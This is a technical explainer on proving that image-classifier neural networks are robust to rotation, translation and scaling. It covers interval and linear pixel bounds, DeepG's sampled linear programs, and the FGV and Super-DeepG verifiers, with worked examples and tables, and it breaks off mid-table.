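# Sound linear bounds on pixel values under rotation, translation and scaling

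## Transformed images as functions of a few parameters

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as the digit in a handwriting sample or the kind of object in a photograph. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and a network that labels a picture correctly can mislabel it after the picture is rotated by a few degrees, shifted by a pixel or two, or slightly enlarged. Geometric robustness verification tries to prove that the network keeps the correct label for a given picture over a whole range of rotations, shifts or scale factors. The demand comes from fields where testing on examples doesn't give enough assurance. In *Certified geometric robustness*, for example, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) aim at networks that detect runways while an aircraft lands, although their method so far covers only classifiers.

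In 2019 Singh, Gehr and two colleagues published DeepPoly, a verifier they used to prove robustness to rotations. The same year, *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues) presented DeepG, which also handles translation, scaling, shearing and changes of contrast and brightness, alone or in combination. Later work mostly either refines DeepG or gives up some of its precision for speed. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) introduced FGV, a much faster verifier designed to run during network training. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) introduced PWL, which replaces each of DeepG's straight bounds with several pieces. Cohen and colleagues rebuilt DeepG for graphics processors as Super-DeepG. All these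 methods give deterministic guarantees, so if the program is correct and issues a certificate, the stated range contains no exception. Randomised smoothing, a separate family of methods, gives guarantees that hold only with some probability. DeepG, FGV, PWL and Super-DeepG all start from the same description of a transformed image.

### From the output pixel back to the original

The origin of the coordinates is at the centre of the picture. Rotating the picture by moving each pixel to its new position works poorly, because the new positions rarely fall on the pixel grid. If the picture doubles in size, neighbouring pixels land two spacings apart with nothing between them, and if it shrinks, several pixels land on the same grid position.

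Programs therefore run the transformation backwards. For each pixel of the output grid they compute the point of the original picture that lands there, which is the pixel's preimage, and the output pixel takes its value from that point. Every output pixel then receives exactly one value. The numbers that fix the transformation, such as an angle or a shift, are the transformation parameters. Cohen and colleagues list the inverse maps:

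| Transformation | Transformation parameters | Preimage of the output pixel (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | angle φ | (x cos φ + y sin φ, −x sin φ + y cos φ) |
| Translation | shifts v₁ and v₂ | (x − v₁, y − v₂) |
| Scaling | factor λ | (x/λ, y/λ) |
| Shearing | factor m | (x − m·y, y) |

Yang and colleagues write the scale factor as 1 + λ, so a 5% enlargement is λ = 0.05 in their notation and λ = 1.05 in the table. As the parameter grows, the preimage moves in a straight line at constant speed under translation and shearing, along a circle under rotation, and along a ray from the centre at a changing speed under scaling. Rotation and scaling are therefore nonlinear in their parameter even before pixel values are considered.

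A program can combine several transformations by composing their maps. To scale, rotate and then shear a picture, it applies the inverse shear to the output coordinates, then the inverse rotation, then the inverse scaling, and reads the original picture only once, at the end.

Contrast and brightness adjustments change pixel values but not positions. If ξ is the value at the preimage, the output pixel has the value αξ + β, where α sets the contrast and β the brightness. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 leaves the image unchanged. Yang and colleagues again use α for the deviation from 1, so their formula is (1 + α)ξ + β, and they clip the result to the range from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

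### Reading a value between pixels

A preimage usually has fractional coordinates, but the original picture has values only at its pixels, so the value at the preimage has to be interpolated. All four methods use bilinear interpolation, which averages the values of the four pixels surrounding the point, giving more weight to the nearer ones. The square between those four pixels is called the interpolation cell.

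The formula in Balunović and colleagues needs one warning. Their coordinates are odd integers, so neighbouring pixels lie two units apart and a shift by one pixel changes a coordinate by 2. In a 28×28 picture the columns sit at −27, −25 and so on up to 27. If the cell has its lower-left corner at (i, j) and p holds the values of the original pixels, then

I(x, y) = ¼ · Σ p(i+δ, j+ε) · (2 − |i+δ − x|) · (2 − |j+ε − y|),

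where the sum runs over the four corners, that is, over δ and ε equal to 0 or 2. A corner's weight falls from 1 at the corner itself to 0 at the opposite sides of the cell, and the four weights always add up to 1. Batten and colleagues use pixels one unit apart; the 2s then become 1s and the factor ¼ disappears. Inside a cell the formula is a polynomial of degree 2, because x and y multiply each other. The value passes continuously from one cell to the next, though with a kink at the border.

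Balunović and colleagues carry one example through their whole paper, and it is worth working in full. The picture is a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of such digits, and the pixel is (5, 1), in the third column to the right of the centre and the first row above it. The rotation is by −π/4, or 45 degrees, for which cos φ = √2/2 and sin φ = −√2/2. The inverse map gives

x′ = 5·(√2/2) − 1·(√2/2) = 2√2 ≈ 2.83,
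y′ = 5·(√2/2) + 1·(√2/2) = 3√2 ≈ 4.24.

This point lies in the cell that spans 1 to 3 horizontally and 3 to 5 vertically. Its nearest corner, (3, 5), receives a weight of about 0.57. The corner (3, 3) receives 0.35, and (1, 5) and (1, 3) together receive the remaining 0.09 or so. The weighted average of that digit's pixel values at the four corners is about 0.30, which is the value of pixel (5, 1) in the rotated picture.

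A preimage can also fall outside the original image. By default, Yang and colleagues, like Balunović and colleagues, treat the area outside as black, so a shifted image gains a dark strip along one edge. An alternative is to repeat the border pixels. The choice affects what a certificate means, because a real camera that turned slightly would capture more of the scene in that strip.

### One function per pixel

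The example used one particular angle. If the angle varies while the picture and the pixel stay fixed, the value of pixel (5, 1) becomes a function of the angle. As the angle changes, the preimage moves along a circle of radius √26 ≈ 5.1 around the centre, passing through one cell after another, and the interpolated value rises and falls with the nearby pixel values. For positive rotations, Balunović and colleagues report a value of 0.98 at 0.1 radians and 0.44 at 0.7 radians.

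The same holds for any combination of transformations. If κ is the list of all transformation parameters, the pixel value function of the output pixel (x, y) takes κ, computes the preimage, interpolates there and applies the change of contrast and brightness. The original picture's pixel values are constants in this function. An MNIST picture has 28 × 28 = 784 such functions, and a colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072, one for each pixel in each of three colour channels. All the functions for a given picture depend on the same κ, which might be a single angle.

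The user of a verifier gives an interval for each parameter, and the parameter box is the set of all κ within those intervals. For rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction, the box is the interval from −30° to 30°. If scaling, contrast and brightness can also vary, the box has four dimensions. The verifier tries to prove that the network labels the transformed picture correctly at every κ in the box.

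### Why a list of angles is not enough

The obvious way to check the claim is to try many values of κ, and for rotation without interpolation this amounts to a proof. In *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) round every rotated coordinate to the nearest whole pixel. As the angle changes, a pixel's position moves along a circle, and its rounded position changes only where the circle crosses a line halfway between two rows or two columns. Their tool, VeriVis, computes the angles of all these crossings for all pixels. Between two neighbouring angles on the list, the picture always matches the picture at one of those two angles, so running the network at each listed angle covers the entire range.

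The list is finite, with at most 95,496 entries for a picture of 299×299 pixels and rotations of up to 2 degrees either way. For a picture of n pixels, the number of entries grows at worst like n² for rotation and scaling, and like n³ for shearing. Unlike the later methods, this one needs no access to the inside of the network, so Pei and colleagues could apply it to commercial image recognition services as well as to networks of their own choosing. It verified about 31.7% of the test images on average across their systems and transformations.

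However, the proof depends on the rounding. Under bilinear interpolation, even the smallest change of angle shifts the four weights, so in general the picture changes within any interval of angles, however short. The range now contains uncountably many different pictures, as Balunović and colleagues point out, so they cannot all be listed. A network that answers correctly at 10 degrees and at 10.1 degrees may still err at some angle between the two, and testing more angles narrows such gaps but does not close them.

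### Enclose, then verify

The solution is to reason about a whole set of pictures at once, in two stages. The first stage builds an enclosure, a region in the space of all pictures that contains every transformed picture the parameter box allows. The exact set of transformed pictures is too irregular to compute with, so the region also contains pictures that no transformation produces. In the second stage, a network verifier, a program such as DeepPoly, tries to prove that the network labels everything in the region correctly. If it succeeds, the network labels every transformed picture correctly, because the region contains them all.

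This argument fails if the enclosure misses even a few of the transformed images, because the verifier's success then implies nothing about the missed ones. This is why researchers in this area insist on soundness. A bound on a pixel's value is sound if it holds for every κ in the parameter box, not just for the values someone has tried. Sound bounds on all the pixels together give an enclosure that contains every transformed image.

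Failure in the second stage is less conclusive. A verifier typically computes a lower bound on the margin by which the correct class outscores each rival. If the bound is positive for every rival, the proof is complete. If it is negative for some rival, the network may misclassify a real transformed picture, or it may misclassify only surplus pictures in the enclosure. It may also classify the entire enclosure correctly, with the verifier's approximations too crude to show it. Batten and colleagues therefore call the property undecided in this case. Undecided cases can be common. In one experiment, Balunović and colleagues combined scaling, rotation and changes of contrast and brightness on MNIST digits. They found no misclassification in 100 random transformations of each picture, but the proof succeeded for only 34.0% of the pictures. The other two thirds may also be safe. A tighter enclosure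 would settle some of them, which is why so much of the effort goes into the first stage.

The first enclosure that network verifiers handled, the ball used in work on robustness to noise, is poorly suited to rotations because they can change individual pixels a great deal. In the simplest case, the ball contains every picture in which each pixel differs from the original by at most some ε. Pixel (5, 1) must be close to 1 in the unrotated digit, since it is still 0.98 after a turn of 0.1 radians, but it falls to 0.30 at −π/4. A ball around the original that contains this rotated picture therefore needs an ε above 0.6. Any ball with ε of 0.5 or more contains the picture that is uniformly grey at 0.5. No sound verifier could certify balls of that size around both a 3 and an 8, because both would contain the grey picture and no network can label it correctly as both digits. A turn of 45 degrees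 is large, but smaller turns cause the same trouble at the edges of strokes, where a rotation of about 6 degrees moves a pixel ten spacings from the centre by a full spacing, possibly from ink to background.

One problem with the ball is that it allows the same amount of change in every pixel, although pixels near the centre or in a blank area hardly change. Giving each pixel its own interval bound, a pair of constants between which its value stays, would fix this. But the pixels could still vary independently of one another, whereas in a real rotation one angle determines them all.

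DeepG and the methods that refine it use linear bounds to keep that connection. For each pixel value function p(κ) they look for coefficients such that

w·κ + b ≤ p(κ) ≤ w′·κ + b′ for every κ in the parameter box.

With one parameter, these bounds are straight lines below and above the curve; with more, they are planes or hyperplanes. An interval bound is the special case in which w and w′ are zero. A picture belongs to the enclosure if a single κ in the box satisfies the inequalities of all the pixels.

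Suppose the parameter θ runs from 0 to 1, one pixel lies between 0.9θ and 0.9θ + 0.1, and another lies between 0.9 − 0.9θ and 1 − 0.9θ. Interval bounds would only place each pixel between 0 and 1, so the sum of the two pixels could be anything from 0 to 2. The linear bounds keep the sum between 0.9 and 1.1 because θ cancels. A network's first layer computes weighted sums of pixels, so cancellation of this kind directly tightens the bounds on that layer's outputs. The network verifier carries the linear constraints through the network layer by layer to bound the class scores.

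## Bounding each operation in turn, and why the error grows

To compute a rotated pixel, a program takes a sine and a cosine, does a few multiplications and additions, computes four interpolation weights and takes a weighted sum. Each of these operations is easy to bound. A verifier can therefore start from the interval of allowed angles, bound the sine and cosine, use those bounds to bound the preimage, and then bound the weights and the pixel value. The final bounds are sound if every step is sound. DeepG was designed to replace this approach, which is called bound propagation.

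### Intervals through a rotation

The simplest version keeps a constant lower bound and a constant upper bound for every intermediate quantity. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) used it in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* for what they describe as the first robustness proofs for rotations with interpolation.

In interval arithmetic, the sum of a number in [a, b] and a number in [c, d] lies in [a + c, b + d], and their product lies between the smallest and largest of ac, ad, bc and bd. These bounds are exact if the two numbers vary independently. Otherwise they are still sound but can be far too wide. For example, if t is between 0 and 1, t − t is always 0, but interval subtraction gives [−1, 1] because it treats the two occurrences of t as independent.

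The same thing happens to pixel (5, 1) of the handwritten digit. Let φ now be the size of the turn, in the same direction as in the earlier example, so that φ = π/4 again brings the preimage to (2.83, 4.24). The preimage is then (5 cos φ − sin φ, 5 sin φ + cos φ). For φ between 0 and π/4, interval arithmetic gives:

| Quantity | Interval arithmetic | True range |
|---|---|---|
| cos φ | [0.71, 1] | [0.71, 1] |
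| sin φ | [0, 0.71] | [0, 0.71] |
| 5 cos φ − sin φ | [2.83, 5] | [2.83, 5] |
| 5 sin φ + cos φ | [0.71, 4.54] | [1, 4.24] |

The bounds on the first coordinate are exact because both of its terms fall as the angle grows, so they reach their extremes together. In the second coordinate, one term rises while the other falls. Its lower bound of 0.71 would require a sine of 0 and a cosine of 0.71, so the angle would have to be 0 and π/4 at the same time. The interval is about 18% too wide, which would be tolerable if this were the only error.

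The larger loss comes when the verifier combines the two coordinates. Their intervals describe a rectangle, here 2.17 units wide and 3.83 high, whereas the true preimages form a circular arc 5.1 units from the centre of the picture. One corner of the rectangle is 2.9 units from the centre and another is 6.75 units away. The arc passes through three interpolation cells but the rectangle overlaps six, so the interpolation has to account for twelve original pixels instead of eight.

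The original pixel at (3, 1) shows how much precision this loses. Along the arc, its weight never exceeds about 0.08. But the rectangle also contains the point (3, 1), and a preimage there would give the pixel a weight of 1. If this pixel were black and all the others white, the rotated pixel's value would never fall below about 0.92, but any method that uses only the rectangle has to allow for 0. Tighter bounds on the coordinates wouldn't help, because (3, 1) also lies in the rectangle formed by their true ranges.

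Interval arithmetic loses more precision on the weights. In a cell that the rectangle covers completely, each of the four weights can take any value from 0 to 1. The intervals do not record that the weights add up to 1, so a cell whose four corners all have the value 0.5 gets the bounds [0, 2].

Singh and colleagues tried to limit this error. Their interpolation differs slightly from bilinear interpolation. A pixel's weight is 1 minus its distance from the preimage in pixel spacings, or 0 if that is negative, and the program divides the weights by their sum. For every combination of rows and columns that could surround the preimage, they narrow the coordinates to fit and compute an interval for the pixel value. The final interval covers all these cases. They compute each case's interval twice, once by interval arithmetic and once from the fact that a weighted average lies between the smallest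 and largest values averaged. Both intervals are sound, so they can keep the overlap. For the uniformly grey cell, the second computation gives exactly 0.5.

The method can also start from an image whose pixels are intervals, so it can cover rotations of noisy versions of the original. The bounds are still too coarse for wide ranges of angles, so Singh and colleagues cut the range into n equal parts and run DeepPoly on each. Because these runs take a lot of computation, they cut each part again into m pieces, apply only the interval analysis to the pieces, and enclose the m results in one box. This box is usually tighter than one computed from the whole part at once, and it requires no extra DeepPoly runs.

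Balunović and colleagues extended the interval method to the other transformations as a baseline for DeepG. They gave both methods the same sub-boxes, the same network verifier and roughly the same running time. For rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, the interval method certified 7.1% of the correctly classified MNIST digits and DeepG certified 87.8%. For rotations of up to 10 degrees on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the interval method certified 28.4% and DeepG 87.8%. For shifts of MNIST digits by up to 2 pixels in each direction, the interval method certified none and DeepG 77.0%.

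For shifts, the rectangle is exact because every point in it is the preimage for some pair of shifts. Bounding the coordinates therefore introduces no error, so all of the error must come later, from the weights and from the use of constants, which discard the relationship between pixels.

### Linear rules for each operation

An obvious repair is to let the intermediate bounds depend on the parameters. DeepPoly does something similar inside a neural network. It gives each quantity an interval, along with one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound in terms of earlier quantities. To find the range of a quantity, it substitutes the bounds of the earlier quantities and repeats this until only the inputs remain.

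Under this scheme, the lower bound of a sum is the sum of its terms' lower bounds, except that a term's upper bound replaces its lower bound when its coefficient is negative. Singh and colleagues prove that their rule for weighted sums is exact, meaning that it adds no error to what the terms already carry.

The second coordinate of the example shows how much this helps. Between 0 and π/4 the sine lies between 0.9φ and 0.93φ + 0.02, and the cosine between 1 − 0.38φ and 1.08 − 0.38φ. Five times the first pair plus the second gives

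1 + 4.12φ ≤ 5 sin φ + cos φ ≤ 1.18 + 4.27φ.

At each angle, these bounds are at most 0.30 apart, compared with 3.83 for interval arithmetic. They confine the preimage to a narrow strip around its true path instead of a large rectangle.

Multiplication is harder, because the product of two varying quantities is not linear. If s lies in [a, b] and t in [c, d], then (s − a)(t − c) cannot be negative, and neither can (b − s)(t − c). Multiplying out gives a standard pair of linear bounds:

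c·s + a·t − a·c ≤ s·t ≤ c·s + b·t − b·c.

The gap between the two bounds is (b − a)(t − c), which can be as large as the product of the widths of the two ranges. This is harmless for narrow ranges, but when both factors run from 0 to 1, the rule only bounds the product between 0 and t.

Bilinear interpolation consists of such products. Let s and t be the horizontal and vertical position of the preimage within its cell, each from 0 to 1. The four weights are st, s(1 − t), (1 − s)t and (1 − s)(1 − t). The rule above gives them all a lower bound of 0 and upper bounds of t, 1 − t, t and 1 − t. In a cell that is white at every corner, the interpolated value is always 1, but the sum of these bounds allows anything from 0 to 2. This happens because the linear rules, like intervals, don't preserve the constraint that the four weights add up to 1.

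Crossing from one cell to the next loosens the bounds further if the weights are computed with absolute values and maxima, as Yang and colleagues do. A maximum has a kink, so a single line bounding it from above leaves a gap. For s between −1 and 1, DeepPoly bounds max(0, s) from above by (s + 1)/2, which is 0.5 at s = 0, where the true value is 0.

Some of this loss is deliberate. A product has two natural lower bounds of this kind and two upper bounds, and keeping all four would be tighter. But during substitution, a sum of p terms with two lower bounds each has 2^p possible combinations, so DeepPoly keeps only one lower bound per term. The general method, Polyhedra, does not limit the number of constraints. According to Balunović and colleagues, its running time is exponential in the number of variables in the worst case, and every pixel adds a variable.

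The restricted version uses DeepPoly-style rules for addition and multiplication. The table compares the share of pictures certified with this version, with intervals and with DeepG.

| Transformation | Intervals | Linear rule for each operation | DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, up to 0.25 pixels | 0% | 14% | 90% |
| Scaling, up to 4% | 0% | 23% | 75% |
| Shearing, up to 10% | 0% | 12% | 38% |

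Intervals can sometimes succeed at these transformations, despite the zeros. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, the same authors used intervals to certify 19.1% of pictures for scaling by up to 20%, under different settings. The order of the three methods is the more reliable finding, and it's the same in every row.

Under translation and shearing, the preimage is a linear function of the parameters, so the rule for addition bounds it exactly. The difference between 14% and 90%, or between 12% and 38%, must therefore come from interpolation, the step after computing the coordinates. For scaling, dividing by the scale factor also adds some error.

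### Bounding the whole function at once

The error grows because the rules are applied one after another, not because any of them is poorly chosen. Each rule has to be sound for every combination of values that the previous bounds allow, including combinations that no parameter produces. A wider range for one quantity then widens the gap in the next product. Balunović and colleagues argue that any method of this type accumulates loss at every intermediate result. The worked example supports this, since its bounds allow the weights of a white cell to add up to 2 even though a coordinate is known to within 0.30.

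Balunović and colleagues instead ignore the intermediate quantities and bound the pixel value function p(κ) directly. A linear lower bound on p need only stay below that one curve or surface. It needn't be sound for preimages off the arc or weights that add up to 2, because no κ produces them. The only unavoidable error comes from enclosing a curved function between straight bounds. In their plot for pixel (5, 1) with φ from 0 to π/4, the interval bounds enclose a much larger area than DeepG's bounds.

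The drawback is that DeepG has to search for each bound. Addition and multiplication have formulas that are sound by construction, but there is no known formula for the best line below the brightness of a particular pixel in a particular picture. DeepG evaluates p at sampled parameter values, fits a bound to the results, and then has to prove that the bound also holds between the samples. It repeats this work for every pixel, sub-box and picture.

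How much this computing time matters depends on the network verifier that follows. Balunović and colleagues describe the bounds as a small part of the total running time. With two large networks, computing the bounds took 25 seconds on average, while DeepPoly then needed 528 seconds per picture for one network and 1,652 for the other. Yang and colleagues call computing the bounds the main bottleneck. Both descriptions can be right, because Yang and colleagues carry plain intervals through the network, which takes about 0.004 seconds for 128 CIFAR-10 pictures together. By comparison, even one second per picture for the pixel bounds is far too slow, particularly for computing them at every training step.

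### The Fast Geometric Verifier

Yang and colleagues therefore went back to intervals. Their Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV) makes up for loose bounds with speed. It can compute bounds in a few thousandths of a second, so it can split the parameter range into very many sub-boxes, and even interval bounds are fairly narrow on a small sub-box. For rotations of MNIST digits, they used sub-boxes a quarter of a degree wide. The pixel intervals had an average width of 0.010, and the widest interval in a picture averaged 0.124.

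Graphics processors are fast when they apply the same operation to many numbers at once, but interpolation with intervals doesn't naturally have that form. One output pixel may depend on a single original pixel and the next on four or more, so ordinary programs process them one by one. FGV reorganises the computation into three stages, which Yang and colleagues illustrate with a 3×3-pixel image, its pixels one unit apart, scaled up or down by up to 2%.

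The first stage computes the inverse coordinates, an interval for each coordinate of each pixel's preimage. The top-left pixel is at (−1, 1). Dividing by a scale factor between 0.98 and 1.02 gives [−1.02, −0.98] for its horizontal coordinate and [0.98, 1.02] for its vertical coordinate. The centre pixel stays at (0, 0). The same formula applies to every pixel, so the processor can compute the intervals for all pixels at once.

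The second stage computes what Yang and colleagues call interpolation distances, although they are really the bilinear weights. If the preimage is (u′, v′) and an original pixel sits at (u, v), that pixel's weight is

max(0, 1 − |u′ − u|) · max(0, 1 − |v′ − v|).

FGV evaluates this in interval arithmetic for every pair of output and original pixels, without first working out which pairs matter. For the top-left output pixel, the original pixel in the same place gets a weight in [0.96, 1]. Its neighbours to the right and below each get a weight in [0, 0.02], the diagonal neighbour gets one in [0, 0.0004], and the other five pixels get 0.

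Storing a weight for every pair of original and output pixels would be wasteful. In the small example, only 25 of the 81 pairs can have a weight above 0. An MNIST picture has 784² = 614,656 pairs, and in realistic pictures more than 99% of the weights are typically 0. FGV therefore stores only the nonzero weights, in one long list, with the row and column of the original pixel for each entry, and records how many entries belong to each output pixel.

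In the third stage, the program produces the interpolated image by multiplying each weight in the list by the value of its original pixel and adding up the products for each output pixel. In the example, the top-left pixel has the value 0.55, its three neighbours have the values 0.50, 0.53 and 0.49, and the sum is [0.53, 0.57].

Only this last stage uses the pixel values. The coordinates and weights depend on the transformation and the size of the picture, so FGV can compute them once and reuse them for thousands of pictures and all colour channels. DeepG has no such reuse because each of its bounds is specific to one picture.

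In the small example, FGV's interval is about twice as wide as the true range. Enlarging the picture by 2% lowers the top-left pixel from 0.55 to about 0.549, and shrinking it by 2% brings in some black from outside and lowers the pixel to about 0.528, so the true range is roughly [0.528, 0.550]. FGV's upper end is too high because it combines a weight of 1 for the pixel itself, which occurs only when the scale is unchanged, with neighbouring weights that occur only at the largest enlargement, and these weights add up to 1.04. Singh and colleagues applied the rule that an average cannot exceed the largest value averaged. This rule would lower the upper end to 0.55, but FGV's published algorithm does not include it.

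Yang and colleagues report that FGV certifies a picture between 60 and about 42,600 times faster than DeepG. Three of their comparisons are:

| Data and range | DeepG: certified, seconds per picture | FGV: certified, seconds per picture | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 86.0%, 19.12 | 94.2%, 0.00045 | 42,623 |
| MNIST, shifts up to 2 pixels | 77.0%, 367.82 | 89.8%, 0.0090 | 40,949 |
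| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 65.0%, 78.18 | 63.2%, 0.465 | 168 |

These percentages count all test pictures, including those the network misclassifies without any transformation, so some differ from the rates that Balunović and colleagues give. The smallest ratio is 60, for a combination of four transformations on CIFAR-10. On MNIST the smallest is 2,933, for a combination of five, according to Yang and colleagues' conference poster. The advantage is smaller on CIFAR-10 partly because FGV needs much narrower sub-boxes there. For rotation, Cohen and colleagues list a width of 0.0002 degrees, which means 100,000 sub-boxes for each picture. Semantify-NN, a verifier that Mohapatra and colleagues published in 2020, also bounds rotations with intervals but works sequentially on an ordinary processor. In Yang and colleagues' tests, FGV's bounding step was 8,600 to 20,600 times faster than Semantify-NN's.

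The speed ratios were measured on one machine, but the two verifiers weren't doing the same task. Their networks had the same architecture but different training, and FGV's were trained to be easy to certify with interval bounds. DeepG handled 100 pictures per experiment and FGV 10,000, in batches large enough that processing the weights added very little time per picture. DeepG also has no graphics-processor version of its bounding step, so part of the ratio reflects hardware.

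The high certified rates in the table therefore come from FGV combined with its training method, and do not show that its bounds are as good as DeepG's. On a CIFAR-10 network that was not trained for use with FGV, Cohen and colleagues found that FGV certified at most 23% of pictures for rotations of up to 10 degrees, however finely they split the range, while Super-DeepG certified 65%.

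## Fitting a candidate bound to sampled parameter values

Every pixel value function has infinitely many sound linear lower bounds. If a transformation only moves pixels, the constant 0 is one of them because pixel values are never negative, but it gives almost no information about the image. DeepG needs a criterion for comparing bounds and a way to find the best one.

### The smallest average gap

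Balunović and colleagues prefer the bound that lies closest to the function on average. For the lower bound of a pixel value function p over a parameter box B, the ideal problem is to choose w and b so as to

minimise (1/V) · ∫ (p(κ) − w·κ − b) dκ over B,
subject to w·κ + b ≤ p(κ) for every κ in B,

where V is the volume of the box, or simply its length if there is one parameter. The integral divided by V is the average gap between the function and the bound. The upper bound solves the same problem turned upside down.

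The average of p over the box does not depend on w or b, and the average of a linear function over a box equals its value at the centre. Minimising the average gap therefore means finding the sound linear bound with the highest value at the centre. For pixel (5, 1) of the handwritten digit, with angles from 0 to π/4, this is the sound line with the highest value at π/8.

The hard part is the constraint, which contains one inequality for every κ in the box, and so infinitely many.

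### The sampled linear program

DeepG replaces both the integral and the constraint with samples. It draws P parameter values κ₁, …, κ_P at random from the box, computes the pixel value at each, and then solves

minimise (1/P) · Σ (p(κₖ) − w·κₖ − b),
subject to w·κₖ + b ≤ p(κₖ) for k = 1, …, P.

The pixel values p(κₖ) are now known numbers, and the unknowns w and b appear only in sums and in products with constants. This makes the problem a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. With one transformation parameter, it has two unknowns and P inequalities, no matter how irregular the curve is between the samples.

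Each program is small, but there are many. An MNIST picture has 784 pixels, and each needs a lower and an upper bound, so DeepG solves 1,568 programs for every sub-box. For a CIFAR-10 picture, it solves 6,144 per sub-box, or about 123,000 in total if the rotation range from −10° to 10° is split into one-degree sub-boxes. The programs are independent, so a computer can solve several at once, but DeepG still has to pass each one to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver.

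The running example uses five angles between 0 and π/4. Balunović and colleagues report 1.07 − 0.90φ as the solution for the lower bound.

| Angle φ | Pixel value | 1.07 − 0.90φ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0 |

The line passes through the first and last samples and stays below the other three. Between the first and last samples, the pixel value falls by 0.54 while the angle grows by 0.6, so the slope is −0.90. The average gap is 0.092.

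No other line does better. In the sampled problem, the goal is to find the permitted line that is highest at the mean of the sampled angles, 0.38, just as the goal in the ideal problem is to find the one that is highest at the centre of the box. Any permitted line is at most 0.98 at φ = 0.1 and at most 0.44 at φ = 0.7. Since 0.38 lies between these two angles, the line's height there is at most the corresponding weighted average of 0.98 and 0.44, which is 0.728, and the published line reaches exactly that height.

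For the upper bound, the same five samples give the line 1.02 − 0.25φ, which passes through the samples at 0.2 and 0.4 and lies 0.105 above the five samples on average. The upper and lower lines are therefore about 0.20 apart on average at the sampled angles. Two constants enclosing the same samples would be at least 0.54 apart.

However, neither line is a proven bound yet. Every sound line satisfies the sampled constraints, but a line can satisfy all of them and still cross the curve between samples or beyond the outermost ones. The lower line in the example does this, since its value at φ = 0 is 1.07 and no pixel value exceeds 1. The linear program therefore gives only a candidate bound, which DeepG then shifts until it is sound. The shift changes b but not w, so the sampled fit determines the final slope but not the final height.

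The linear program uses only a function's values at chosen points, so it is not specific to images. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) applies the same technique to the product σ(x)·y, where σ is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. This product occurs in some networks that process sequences. A linear program fits a plane to samples of the product, and a later step adjusts the plane's height.

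### A formula in place of the solver

General-purpose linear programming solvers are poorly suited to graphics processors, so in Super-DeepG, Cohen and colleagues solve DeepG's sampled problem without one. For a single parameter, their method needs little more than a table of slopes.

An optimal line always touches at least one sample. If a lower line touched none, all its gaps would be positive, and raising it by half the smallest gap would reduce the average gap without passing any sample, so the original line could not have been optimal. Super-DeepG can therefore try each sample as the touching point, find the best line through it, and keep the best line overall.

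Suppose the line has slope a and touches the sample at angle φₜ, where the pixel value is pₜ. Its gap at any other sample k is

(pₖ − pₜ) − a·(φₖ − φₜ),

and this must not be negative. For a sample to the right of the touching point, φₖ − φₜ is positive, so a can be at most (pₖ − pₜ)/(φₖ − φₜ), the slope of the straight line joining the two samples. For a sample to the left, dividing by a negative number reverses the inequality and a must be at least that slope. Taken together, the samples confine a to an interval that runs from the largest joining slope on the left to the smallest joining slope on the right.

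To see which end of this interval is best, average the gap over all the samples. If φ̄ is the mean angle and p̄ the mean pixel value, the average gap is

(p̄ − pₜ) − a·(φ̄ − φₜ).

When the touching sample lies to the left of the mean angle, φ̄ − φₜ is positive and a larger slope reduces the gap, so the largest permitted slope is optimal. When the sample lies to the right, the smallest is optimal. When it lies at the mean, all permitted slopes are equally good.

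The 28 April 2026 version of Cohen and colleagues' paper appears to swap these two cases. Read literally, it would mean taking the smallest joining slope to the right of the last sample, where there are no samples. This is probably a misprint, since their program reproduces DeepG's results.

Applied to the lower bound in the running example, the rule gives:

| Touching sample | Slope must be at least | Slope must be at most | Best line |
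|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | no limit | −0.90 | slope −0.90, average gap 0.092 |
| 0.2 | −0.10 | −1.06 | none |
| 0.4 | −0.20 | −1.60 | none |
| 0.5 | −0.475 | −1.75 | none |
| 0.7 | −0.90 | no limit | slope −0.90, average gap 0.092 |

The first and last samples give the same line, which is the one DeepG's solver found. At the three middle samples the requirements contradict each other, because any line through one of them would pass above some other sample. A program has to discard these cases explicitly. If it used the slope of −1.06 at the second sample without checking, it would compute an average gap of 0.041. This looks better than the optimum only because the line passes 0.096 above the first sample, which counts as a negative gap.

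The upper bound is a better test of the rule because here every sample can be a touching point. The inequalities are reversed, and the best line is now the lowest permitted one at the mean angle. A line touching the sample at 0.2 can have any slope from −0.25 to −0.10. The mean lies to the right of this sample, so −0.25 is the best slope, with an average gap of 0.105 compared with 0.132 for −0.10. A line touching the sample at 0.4, just to the right of the mean, can have any slope from −1.30 to −0.25, and the best is again −0.25. Both samples give the line 1.02 − 0.25φ. The best lines through the samples at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7 have larger average gaps of 0.132, 0.126 and 0.180, so the program rejects them.

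Given the same samples, the enumeration and the linear program reach the same optimum, but Super-DeepG uses only subtractions, divisions and comparisons, which a graphics processor can carry out for all pixels together. However, it has to compare every sample with every other one. Ten samples give 90 ordered pairs per pixel and 1,000 samples give 999,000, and the count grows even faster with several transformation parameters. The method therefore benefits considerably if a small number of samples is enough.

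### How many samples are enough

Balunović and colleagues prove that the fit approaches the ideal bound as the number of samples grows, but in practice a few samples seem to give most of the benefit. Cohen and colleagues varied the number of samples for rotations of MNIST digits by up to 30 degrees. With sub-boxes 6 degrees wide, a width they chose to make any effect visible, they saw no major improvement in the certified rate beyond about 10 samples. With sub-boxes of half a degree, the rate did not change.

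They also ran six of their comparisons with DeepG a second time, using only 10 samples:

| Data and range | Samples at first | Certified | Seconds per picture | Certified with 10 samples | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 1,000 | 86% | 1.14 | 86% | 0.13 |
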